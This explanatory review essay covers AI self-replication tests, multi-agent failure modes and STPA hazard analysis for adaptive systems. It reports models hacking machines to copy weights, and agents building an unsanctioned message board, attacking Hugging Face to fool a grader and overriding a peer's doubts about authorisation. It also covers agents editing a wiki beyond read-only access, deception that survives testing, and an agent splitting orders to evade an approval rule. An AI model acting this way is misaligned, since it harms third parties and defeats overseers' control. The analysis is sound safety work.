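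Müller's team and Boudry disagree about whether a large number of human selectors still count as breeders. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and Müller's team think the result looks more like ecology than husbandry, because users, platforms and criminals all favour different traits. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of people bred dogs for different traits without a central plan. Boudry is right that a modified model stops spreading if nobody chooses to run it. But domesticated systems can still be unsafe, because people can choose harmful traits. Boudry accepts that systems bred for engagement or attack may do social harm, as cigarettes have.

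The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence weakens control. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which surpassed every grandmaster long ago and is no harder to control than before. This counterexample is weak because a chess program only chooses moves, while an agent that can write code and reach servers could affect its own copying.

A third disagreement concerns deception. Müller's team say that AI systems already deceive people well enough to hide which of them are safe. Boudry says that these systems only appear to deceive, as models trained on human writing do when a situation calls for it, and adds that developers retrain models that deceive. If Boudry is right, such behaviour makes developers less likely to keep a model. However, retraining removes only the deception that developers detect, and could favour models that behave well when tested, much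 as Ofria's tests favoured programs that hid their fast copying.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives a system leverage over people, which the system might use to gain the ability to replicate. They also argue that breeders will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour rather than their inner workings, so rare catastrophic failures could go unnoticed. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 tasks.

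Boudry responded again the same month in *What Does AI Want?*, pointing out that dog breeders also judged animals by their visible traits for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but a flaw in one dog affects only that dog and its descendants, while a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy at once. Boudry's stronger point is that a deployed model's future copies don't depend on how successfully it deceives anyone, so it has no evolved interest in deceiving. This is relevant to whether selection will spread deception, but a system can mislead people even if it gains nothing from doing so.

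Finally, they disagree about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, and invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of forgoing a technology, and blames its use against nuclear power for avoidable deaths from air pollution. But Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They still disagree about how tightly to regulate AI that people continue to breed.

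Domestication often makes animals and plants less fit for life in nature, but many have gone feral anyway, as the review *Getting Back to Nature* describes. If AI also went feral, Boudry would expect a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies out with them, but feral AI would be in the same position only while it depended on people to keep its computers running.

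Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They would have an assessor check five properties of a deployment:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or other changes persist and pass to those instances
- how it produces variation, for example by rewriting or merging parts
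- what selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, market success or evasion of controls
- what it can reach, such as cloud computing, robots or an institution's systems

They also want developers to record the ancestry of each agent's components, and to release no agent that can acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Most of these limits are prohibitions rather than measurable thresholds, and they don't specify how much variation or selection a system may have before it counts as evolving.

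### What AI systems have copied in tests

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, reports how often models broke into deliberately vulnerable computers and set up working copies of a model there. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights, while the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI copied Qwen's.

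| Model doing the copying | Weights copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |

The rates rose sharply between successive models from the same company, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the best models of late 2026 would probably achieve higher rates in the same test than the table shows. A successful copy could go on to attack another machine. The model with the highest rate was spreading another model's weights rather than reproducing itself.

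In October 2026, Anthropic reported a test of models small enough to run on cheap household devices, which it told to spread across a simulated network of eight machines. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested to complete every step, and that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The smaller models managed many of the steps separately but could not combine them. Extrapolating from the smaller models' recent progress, Anthropic expected one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year.

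Spreading in these tests was easier than it would be on a real network. Anthropic had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, who heads the software company CIQ, objected that the experimenters launched the programs, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. The tests can still show that a model can carry out the remaining steps, but they can't show whether it would try to spread unasked, and they provide little evidence of how it would fare against protected machines.

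Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment as evidence that AI systems have replicated without being explicitly told to. According to Hintze, research on self-replicating AI has so far dealt only with copying weights, which does not let a system evolve.

### From one copy to a lasting population

A population of self-copying systems lasts only if each copy produces, on average, at least one working successor before someone removes it or it loses its computing power. In the simplest case:

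**successors per copy = number of attempts × success rate**

At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs an average of about three attempts to produce another copy. If only one machine in ten outside the laboratory had a comparable weakness, the success rate would fall to 3.3%, and the average would rise to about 30 attempts. More attempts take more time and give defenders more chances to detect the copy.

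Moving a large model across a monitored company network means transferring hundreds of gigabytes, which would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic, according to experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Small models are easier to move and can run in places that nobody monitors. Anthropic expects a population of small models to be hard to eliminate but slow to grow, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days.

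The May results came from a laboratory, a limit The Guardian put in its headline, *‘No one has done this in the wild’* (2026). Anthropic's October trials were also simulations. Neither set of tests required copies to pay for their own computing, which a lasting population would have to buy, steal or be given. Müller's team considers self-maintenance a threshold that AI has not yet crossed, because people still maintain AI systems. A population that crossed it could persist without evolving, as long as its copies stayed exact. To evolve, it would have to pass on differences that affected copying, over many cycles.

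## Groups of agents that organise themselves

A group of agents can change its behaviour without making new copies or changing any agent's weights. The agents can start to share notes, imitate each other or divide up work, and the group may then do harm that no member did when its developer tested it alone.

Take ten agents that each choose a value for one variable, x. They all gain as the total rises, but past a threshold T the system breaks and the total counts against them:

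**benefit = a + Σx if Σx ≤ T, and a − Σx if Σx > T**

Suppose the threshold T is 100. An agent that chooses 11 when tested alone is far below it. If all ten agents choose 11, the total is 110 and the benefit is a − 110, but if they all choose 10, the benefit is a + 100. No agent can see the others' choices, so none can tell how close the group is to the threshold. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) illustrates this model with overfishing, where each fleet watches its own catch while the total fish population collapses.

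### Why some group failures may be unavoidable

Manheim argues that such failures are partly unavoidable when several systems optimise without coordinating. An agent acts on a model of its surroundings, and every model leaves something out. If the surroundings include other agents, the agent also has to predict what they will do, which depends on what they expect it to do.

Poker shows how quickly interactions between agents become harder to model as agents are added. Two-player Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals, and a third player multiplies that number by 903. Betting is harder still to model, because every bet is a clue to the player's hidden cards and may be deliberately misleading. Manheim also cites a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, and takes it to imply that nobody can perfectly control a system more complex than their model of it. Hard optimisation makes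 the problem worse, because it pushes the system into conditions the model doesn't cover.

Manheim divides the resulting failures into five kinds:

- In accidental steering, agents jointly push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, as in the threshold example.
- In a coordination failure, agents clash although their goals are compatible. Scientists who all want more research done may spend so much effort competing for grants that less gets done.
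- In adversarial optimisation, one agent exploits the gaps in another's model, as when a trader moves a price to trigger other traders' programs.
- In input spoofing and filtering, an agent plants false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence.
- In goal co-option, an agent alters the reward, the data or the computer that another agent relies on.

Accidental steering and coordination failures can occur among agents that have no hostility and very little intelligence. Manheim gives the example of two pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, and the other's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each rule is sensible for a seller who expects the other price to stay fixed, but together they multiply the price by about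 1.268 every round, which would take a $35 book past $23 million in 57 rounds.

Imperfect control can still be good enough, which weakens Manheim's argument. Three months after the paper came out, the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without anything close to a complete model of the game. Manheim also assumes that the agents do not coordinate explicitly, and accepts that designers can reduce these failures. The argument gives good reason to expect that any assessment will miss some failures, but Manheim does not estimate how many or how bad they will be.

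### The Gradient Institute's six failure modes

A group of agents can fail even when one organisation configures and deploys all of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes six ways this can happen. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote the guidance for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
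|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's mistake becomes the next agent's premise | A forecaster misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents buy materials, book overtime and hire trucks |
| Communication failure | Agents understand the same words differently | An engineering agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and a publicity agent announces that power is back to normal |
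| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on the same model share a blind spot | Five fraud checkers all miss the same scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents agree with each other instead of checking | A panel adopts one agent's plan for social media and ignores trade shows |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent overlooks what the others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250% and ends the surge |
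| Mixed motives | Agents have targets that conflict | A stock agent and a cash-flow agent work against each other |

The examples are invented, so they show how each failure could unfold but not how often it does. The guidance also focuses on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, and describes unreliability as the greater practical risk for most organisations in 2025.

### Cascades of error

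Suppose ten agents work in a chain, and each does its step correctly 99% of the time. If no agent corrects an earlier mistake, the chain produces a correct result with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Every agent would pass a test that requires 98% accuracy, even though about one in ten of the chain's results would be wrong.

Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If five independent checkers each miss 5% of frauds, all five will miss a given fraud about three times in ten million. If all five run on one model and miss exactly the same frauds, that rate is 5%, even though their unanimous verdict looks reassuring. Agents built on different models can also repeat each other's mistakes by conforming, if they see how others voted before they vote.

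The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the standard example of a cascade among automated systems. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The investor's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs often hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. Their trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

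If each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in the next minute, the program's contribution to volume is multiplied by 0.09k every minute, so it grows by itself once k exceeds about 11. This can happen even if every program follows a fixed rule and none of them learns.

The futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes, and the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest. Then an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and the futures soon began to recover.

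Others dispute how much the automated sale and the fast traders were to blame. The exchange that ran the futures market replied that the sale was a small part of that day's trading. In a 2017 article based on trading records, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders had not changed their behaviour as prices fell, which suggests they did not set off the crash. US authorities also charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

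These objections are mostly about what triggered the fall. The recovery is better evidence of what kept it going. No news about the companies in the index came out during the five-second pause in trading, and the selling program kept selling for several minutes while prices rose. The sale alone therefore doesn't explain how far prices fell. A feedback loop among the traders, which the pause broke, explains it fairly well.

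### Miscoordination

In a cascade, an error spreads through the group. Agents can also work against each other even when none has made an error by its own standard. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a retailer's stock agent tries to keep products available while its cash-flow agent tries to avoid tying up money in unsold goods.

The stock agent orders enough of a product to keep three months' supply because it sometimes sells out. The cash-flow agent delays the orders because money is tied up in slow-moving goods. The stock agent responds by marking every order as critical. The cash-flow agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

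The retailer loses its bulk discounts and swings between empty shelves and excess stock, depending on which agent is ahead. Both agents still do well on their own measures, so a manager reading the two performance reports would see no problem.

Each target is reasonable alone, and a review of either agent would probably approve it, but the two targets conflict when combined. Human departments get into similar fights. The approval rule made the conflict worse because the stock agent treated it as one more obstacle to its target, much as an evolved program exploits a loophole in its score. Giving both agents a share of the same overall measure, such as profit after storage costs, would remove some of the conflict, though that measure would have its own loopholes.

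### Collusion

Agents can also coordinate too well. In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published experiments in which two simulated sellers learned to charge high prices. The sellers could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Unlike the eight agents in the experiment by Han and colleagues, they also had no option labelled collusion.

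Each seller used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how much profit each choice will eventually bring:

**Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[profit + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]**

Here s is the pair of prices from the last round, a is the price the seller now picks from 15 options, and s′ and a′ are the next round's situation and choice. The number α sets how fast the estimate changes, and δ sets how much future profits count. In the main version, fully competitive sellers would have charged about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.92. Calvano's team measured where profits fell between those two extremes:

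**profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)**

The gain was usually between 70% and 90% with two sellers, and averaged 64% with three and 56% with four. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one of two sellers to cut its price for a round. The other cut its price too, and both returned to their old prices over the next several rounds. The retaliation usually made the cut unprofitable, which is how human cartels discourage their members from cutting prices.

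Critics doubt that this would happen in real markets. With typical settings, the sellers needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, or some 19 months if prices changed every minute. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when the algorithms also learned from the profits that other prices would have earned. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that high prices may come from sellers exploring too little to discover that undercutting is profitable, rather than from sellers learning to collude.

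The price test favours Calvano's interpretation for these algorithms, because a seller that had merely failed to explore would not be expected to cut its price in response to a rival's cut and then raise it again. The critics are right that the result depends on the design. There is also suggestive evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at competing German petrol stations rose after local rivals had all adopted pricing software, but not when only some had. They had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software, and could not see how it worked.

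### A message board that nobody designed

Calvano's sellers could communicate only through prices, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents built themselves a much richer channel. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses about 1,300 records of the agents' work to reconstruct what happened next. Two of the researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at the safety lab Redwood Research.

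The agents shared an internal store of software packages. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, found that others could see the names of folders it created there, and used a folder name to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

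The attack was also a cascade of error, because it grew out of a mistake the agents shared. They had quickly worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks, but they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated grader would reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool that grader. Hundreds of agents worked on this for days, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers on the first day.

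The agents developed customs on the board that weren't in their instructions. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list had become too long. The practice caught on the next day, when a third agent saw a mailbox and copied it within minutes. Agents also adopted words for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. These didn't always work well. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, although at least one agent accepted a signature without checking it.

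Some agents took risks for the group. The board asked agents with little budget left to run experiments that could show how the grader worked but could also ruin those agents' own tasks. An assessor testing a single agent could not have observed this behaviour, because the agent would have had no group to take risks for.

### How the wiki incident relates to the attack

In September 2026, a group of independent researchers reported that agents had also used DseWiki, a little-used German-language programming wiki, to collaborate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers as saying that the agents were working on a web-lookup task and were meant to have read-only access to the internet. TechSpot explains that the wiki accepted edits through the kind of request that normally only fetches a page, so the agents could edit it with read-only access. The published data cover 14,666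 edits under 3,103 agent names between 11 May and 2 July. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, when a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

OpenAI has confirmed the incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it had not disclosed the incident separately because it was similar to others it had already shared. OpenAI disputes that the activity was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

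The wiki was not the board behind the Hugging Face attack, because the last wiki edits came on 2 July, six days before agents started that board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note in the internal package store to 12 May, one day after the first wiki edit. Agents were therefore improvising communication channels in two places at about the same time, for different tasks. The available evidence suggests that these were two separate events of the same kind at one company, but it does not establish whether the same model was involved in both or whether agents in one place ever knew about the other.

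There may be more such places. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most of these finds are small, much of the activity has not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers usually cannot tell which company ran the agents.

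### What adapted

The model behind most of the attack had changed during its training in May and June. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a side effect of teaching models to work together through an approved tool. Training then rewarded agents that succeeded by improvising their own channels.

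The July runs were evaluations, which normally measure a model without training it. The changes over those days were in the shared text and in how the group used it. An agent that arrived on 10 July found notes, tools and requests that had not existed on 8 July, and behaved differently as a result.

On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the package store and accidentally erased all the messages left there. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents had started two new message boards using new methods. The agent that founded the larger one didn't know about the other. Deleting the messages therefore didn't remove the tendency to build a board, which must have come from the weights, the situation or both.

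Customs such as mailboxes and signatures, on the other hand, seem to have depended on the text on the board. After most of the first wave of agents had stopped, a later wave rediscovered the board and learned to sign messages from what they found there. If OpenAI had wiped the board between the two waves, the later agents might have had to invent signing again. An attacker can also reach agents through the text they leave for one another, as a later section describes.

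### Self-organisation or common training?

The board fits the definition of self-organisation in some ways. Nobody outside the group assigned roles or chose its projects. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and a second confirmed it, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. They had the same training and much the same tasks the day before, so those factors cannot explain the sudden change. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

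Shared training and a shared task explain other facts better. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one model, which had been trained to collaborate in some settings. They also faced the same obstacle, since 198 of the test's 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. If thousands of near-identical agents meet the same obstacle and can use the same shared folder, many of them will independently have the same idea.

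The group also had something like a manager, an agent with an unusually large budget that took over the notes of the board's founder. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. No one had appointed this agent, but the group followed a plan for part of the time, so it was less like the base stations that divide up a territory by local rules alone.

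It is hard to judge from outside how organised the group really was. Wijk and colleagues had six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read the records. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated those agents were.

On this evidence, common training and impossible tasks better explain why the channel appeared and why so many agents used it, while self-organisation better explains what they did there. Some agents with the same training read the board, judged the attack unethical and left, so following the group was not inevitable. Others dropped their objections under pressure. OpenAI describes one agent that had paused because it doubted that it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent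 posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation.

A fair test would run the same model on the same tasks with and without a working channel, then repeat the comparison with a mixture of models and with tasks that are all solvable. Simulations of agent groups, covered later, can do this with fewer resources. OpenAI found that when it tested models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. Changes to individual agents can therefore make a large difference, even to a failure that took hundreds of agents to produce.

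## Hazard analysis of the adaptation loop

Investigators reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face from records afterwards. Hazard analysis is meant to find such failures beforehand, by working out which states of a system could lead to a loss and how the system could get into them. Older methods mostly start with a part breaking, but in the refund agent case and the flash crash, the parts largely worked as designed.

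### Methods that start from failures

Take a heater that warms water as it flows through a tank. A controller measures the temperature of the water leaving the tank and turns the heating element up or down. The danger is that the water comes out scalding.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. Engineers list each component, the ways it can fail, and how each failure affects the rest of the system. For example, the temperature sensor might stick at a low reading, which would make the controller keep heating.

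A fault tree works downwards from the unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose scalding requires both a heating element that sticks on, with a chance of 0.001 in a year, and a safety cut-off that doesn't work, with a chance of 0.01. The tree joins the two with an AND and multiplies them:

**0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or once in 100,000 years**

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to each part of a process. They ask what could cause "more temperature" or "no flow", and what the consequences would be.

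Multiplying the failure probabilities in the fault tree is valid only if the two failures are independent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke from a faulty battery, but the same malfunction shut down the unit that powered this system, so its valves could not move.

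Decomposing a system in this way also assumes that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and that there are no feedback loops. These assumptions were accurate enough for older electromechanical systems, but they fail for an adaptive system, which is a feedback loop by definition.

Sometimes an accident happens even though no part fails. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, probably because its software shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The software was supposed to stop the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. But unfolding the legs also set off the sensors, and the software's requirements didn't mention this. The sensors, the software and the engines all met their specifications. In slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, such cases are "unsafe but not unreliable".

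A good HAZOP team might have caught the lander's problem by asking what would happen if the touchdown signal came early. The older methods let analysts consider interactions but give little help in finding them.

### The four steps of STPA

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Accidents happen when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible cause.

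Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, which can include anything that matters to the people affected, such as lives, money or privacy. They then name the hazards that could lead to those losses. For the lander, the loss is the spacecraft, and one hazard is approaching the ground too fast. Analysts invert this hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the spacecraft must slow to a safe speed before it lands.

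The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. Each controller has a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. The lander's software commands the engines, gets feedback from the legs, and keeps track of whether the spacecraft has landed. A command arrow means only that the controller can send the command, not that anything will obey it.

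In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some context. Leveson and Thomas list four kinds, which they illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- The controller does not give a command that is needed, such as braking after landing.
- It gives a command that causes a hazard, such as braking during take-off.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as braking long after touchdown.
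- It stops too soon or continues too long, such as releasing the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe one might have no effect. In Thomas's (2024) scenario for the lander, the legs vibrate as they unfold, which makes the sensors report a touchdown. The process model then changes to "on the ground", and the software switches off the engines in mid-air. A resulting requirement could be that the software must discard any touchdown signal that arrives while the legs are unfolding. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to build scenarios, meant to help reviewers find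 gaps in the list.

Analysts using STPA assume the worst case, so they record an unsafe control action even if a safeguard already exists. They can rank their findings by the losses involved, but the method does not estimate how likely each finding is. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has found more than the older methods in every comparison. A later section examines this claim.

### Diemert and Weber's extension

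An adaptive system has a second control loop that adjusts the controller in the first. In the X-15-3, for example, one part of the MH-96 moved the tail surfaces and another changed the gain. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to cover both loops. Earlier methods for self-adaptive systems mostly covered hazards in the managed system, on the assumption that the managing system would carry out its changes as intended.

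The example is a water heater. The managed system consists of the tank, the heating element and a controller with three gains, which set how strongly it responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The managing system adjusts these gains so that the water reaches a newly raised target temperature in under 60 seconds. The hazard is water flowing out at more than 90 °C for more than two seconds.

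Diemert and Weber divide the managing system into four active parts and a shared store, a common design known as MAPE-K:

- The monitor records readings from the managed system and its surroundings.
- The analyser checks whether the system is meeting its goals and, if not, generates other configurations it could use.
- The planner picks one of these options and works out how to switch to it.
- The executor makes the switch.
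- The knowledge store holds models of the managed system, its environment and its goals, along with working models for predicting the effect of a change.

Probes carry readings up to the managing system, and effectors carry changes down. Diemert and Weber treat each of the four active parts as a controller that can issue unsafe control actions. The knowledge store is their shared process model, so one wrong entry can affect all four controllers' decisions. An analyst can also add a higher-level controller, such as an engineer who changes the goals.

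### Types of adaptation and the questions they raise

After drawing the control structure, the analyst classifies each adaptation by how it affects safety. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) shows how one heater could fall under any of four types.

Type 0 adaptations do not affect safety-critical functions. The heater's adaptations are Type 0 if an independent monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds of the water passing 90 °C, whatever gains the managing system has chosen.

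In type I, the managing system chooses from a fixed set of options that engineers have shown to be safe in all the conditions the system is built for. The heater might have ten settings, each tested in simulation with every kind of incoming water.

In type II, engineers define the options in advance, but each is safe only under certain conditions. One of the heater's ten settings has very high gains and is safe only if the incoming water flows fast and is colder than 2 °C. The managing system must confirm those conditions before it applies the setting.

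In type III, nobody can list the options in advance or show that they are all safe. Here a neural network controls the heating, and the managing system changes the network's weights and number of layers. Each new network must pass a set of simulations before use. If the water then spends too long near the limit, such as more than 60 seconds in an hour within 5% of it, the managing system resets the controller.

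The type determines which questions the analyst must add to an ordinary STPA:

| Type | When looking for unsafe control actions | When looking for loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No extra questions | Could a probe or effector disturb the managed system, for example by sending so many requests that a critical task runs late? |
| I | Could the analyser, planner or executor generate, choose or apply an option outside the approved set? | Could an effector apply an option wrongly? Could a probe interfere with a safety function? Could the stored options differ from the approved ones, for example through corrupted data? |
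| II | Could these parts apply an option when its safety conditions do not hold? Could the monitor update the knowledge wrongly, late or not at all, or trigger an analysis needlessly? Could the executor fail to record the current configuration correctly and on time? | Could an effector act wrongly? Could a probe send late, inaccurate or no data? Could the stored models be incomplete, wrong or inconsistent? |
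| III | The type II questions, and: could the analyser trigger the fail-safe late or never? Could the planner or executor deliver the fail-safe configuration late or never? | The type II questions, and: could an effector apply the fail-safe late or never? Could the goals be out of date or in conflict, so that the analyser offers unsafe options? |

### From a late reading to scalding water

One unsafe control action that Diemert and Weber found in the type II heater occurs when the monitor is late in updating the knowledge store about the incoming water. Their two papers contain enough detail to construct a full scenario.

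For weeks, the incoming water has been fast and colder than 2 °C. One day it slows and warms up. The probe measures the change, but the monitor records it late. The analyser uses the old readings and determines that conditions suit the high-gain setting. The planner selects that setting, and the executor applies it.

At half the flow, each kilowatt of heating warms the water twice as much, so the controller's corrections are twice as strong as the engineers intended for that setting. They also take longer to reach the outlet. The controller overheats the water before its sensor registers the rise, and the outflow stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds, scalding anyone using it. The X-15-3 had a similar problem when its gain stayed high while its tail surfaces became effective again.

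Every part has worked, except that the monitor updated late once, and even that might be within its specification if nobody set a time limit. A suitable requirement would be for the analyser to reject readings older than a set age and return to a setting that is safe for all water. An FMEA of the tank, element and sensor would probably have missed this scenario, because none of them is faulty.

Diemert and Weber also applied the method to two systems published by other researchers. In one, a network of wireless sensors reports to a building's security staff, and the hazards are missing and inaccurate reports. The other is an unmanned underwater vehicle that changes its speed and sensor settings. It could hit the terrain, fail to collect data, or collect inaccurate data.

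| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Sensor network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

Several findings concern the managing system. In one scenario, interference weakens the sensor network, but no configuration satisfies all of the network's conflicting goals. The planner therefore produces no plan, the network stays as it is, and an incident report never reaches the security staff. In another, the underwater vehicle has an inaccurate model of how speed affects its sensors, so it speeds up and records bad data.

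The counts show that the method produces findings for quite different systems, but they give little indication of how many hazards it misses. The number of scenarios also depends partly on a decision to write only one or two for each unsafe control action. Diemert and Weber did not test whether other analysts would get the same results, or whether the extension finds more than ordinary STPA.

### An illustration: the refund agent

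Nobody has published an STPA of the refund agent, so the following analysis is only an illustration. The loss is the shop's money. The hazard is that the shop's service system pays refunds that its policy does not allow.

The loop starts with a customer's message. The agent can explain the policy, offer an alternative or issue a refund, and the customer then rates the conversation. In the memory design that Shao and colleagues tested, the system saves both successful and failed conversations. When another customer writes, it retrieves relevant ones and adds them to the agent's prompt. These examples influence the agent's next decision, and the new customer then rates that conversation.

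The agent and the payment system are the managed system, and the memory system is the managing system. It monitors by saving conversations and ratings, analyses and plans by choosing which conversations to retrieve, and executes by adding them to the prompt. The saved conversations are its knowledge. Drawing the loop shows that the memory system gets no feedback on whether a refund was justified. The adaptation is type III because nobody can list in advance everything the memory might contain.

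Three unsafe control actions follow:

1. The agent issues a refund when the shop's policy does not allow one.
2. The memory system saves a conversation as a success before anyone has checked whether the refund in it was justified.
3. The memory system continues to supply past conversations for too long after unjustified refunds have started to rise.

One loss scenario explains how the first two could happen. A customer makes an unreasonable demand, the agent gives in, and the customer rates the conversation 99 out of 100. The memory system saves it as a success. Later, another customer asks about exchanges. The memory system retrieves the earlier conversation because it is similar and has a high rating, and the agent copies it by refunding an order that the customer wanted to keep.

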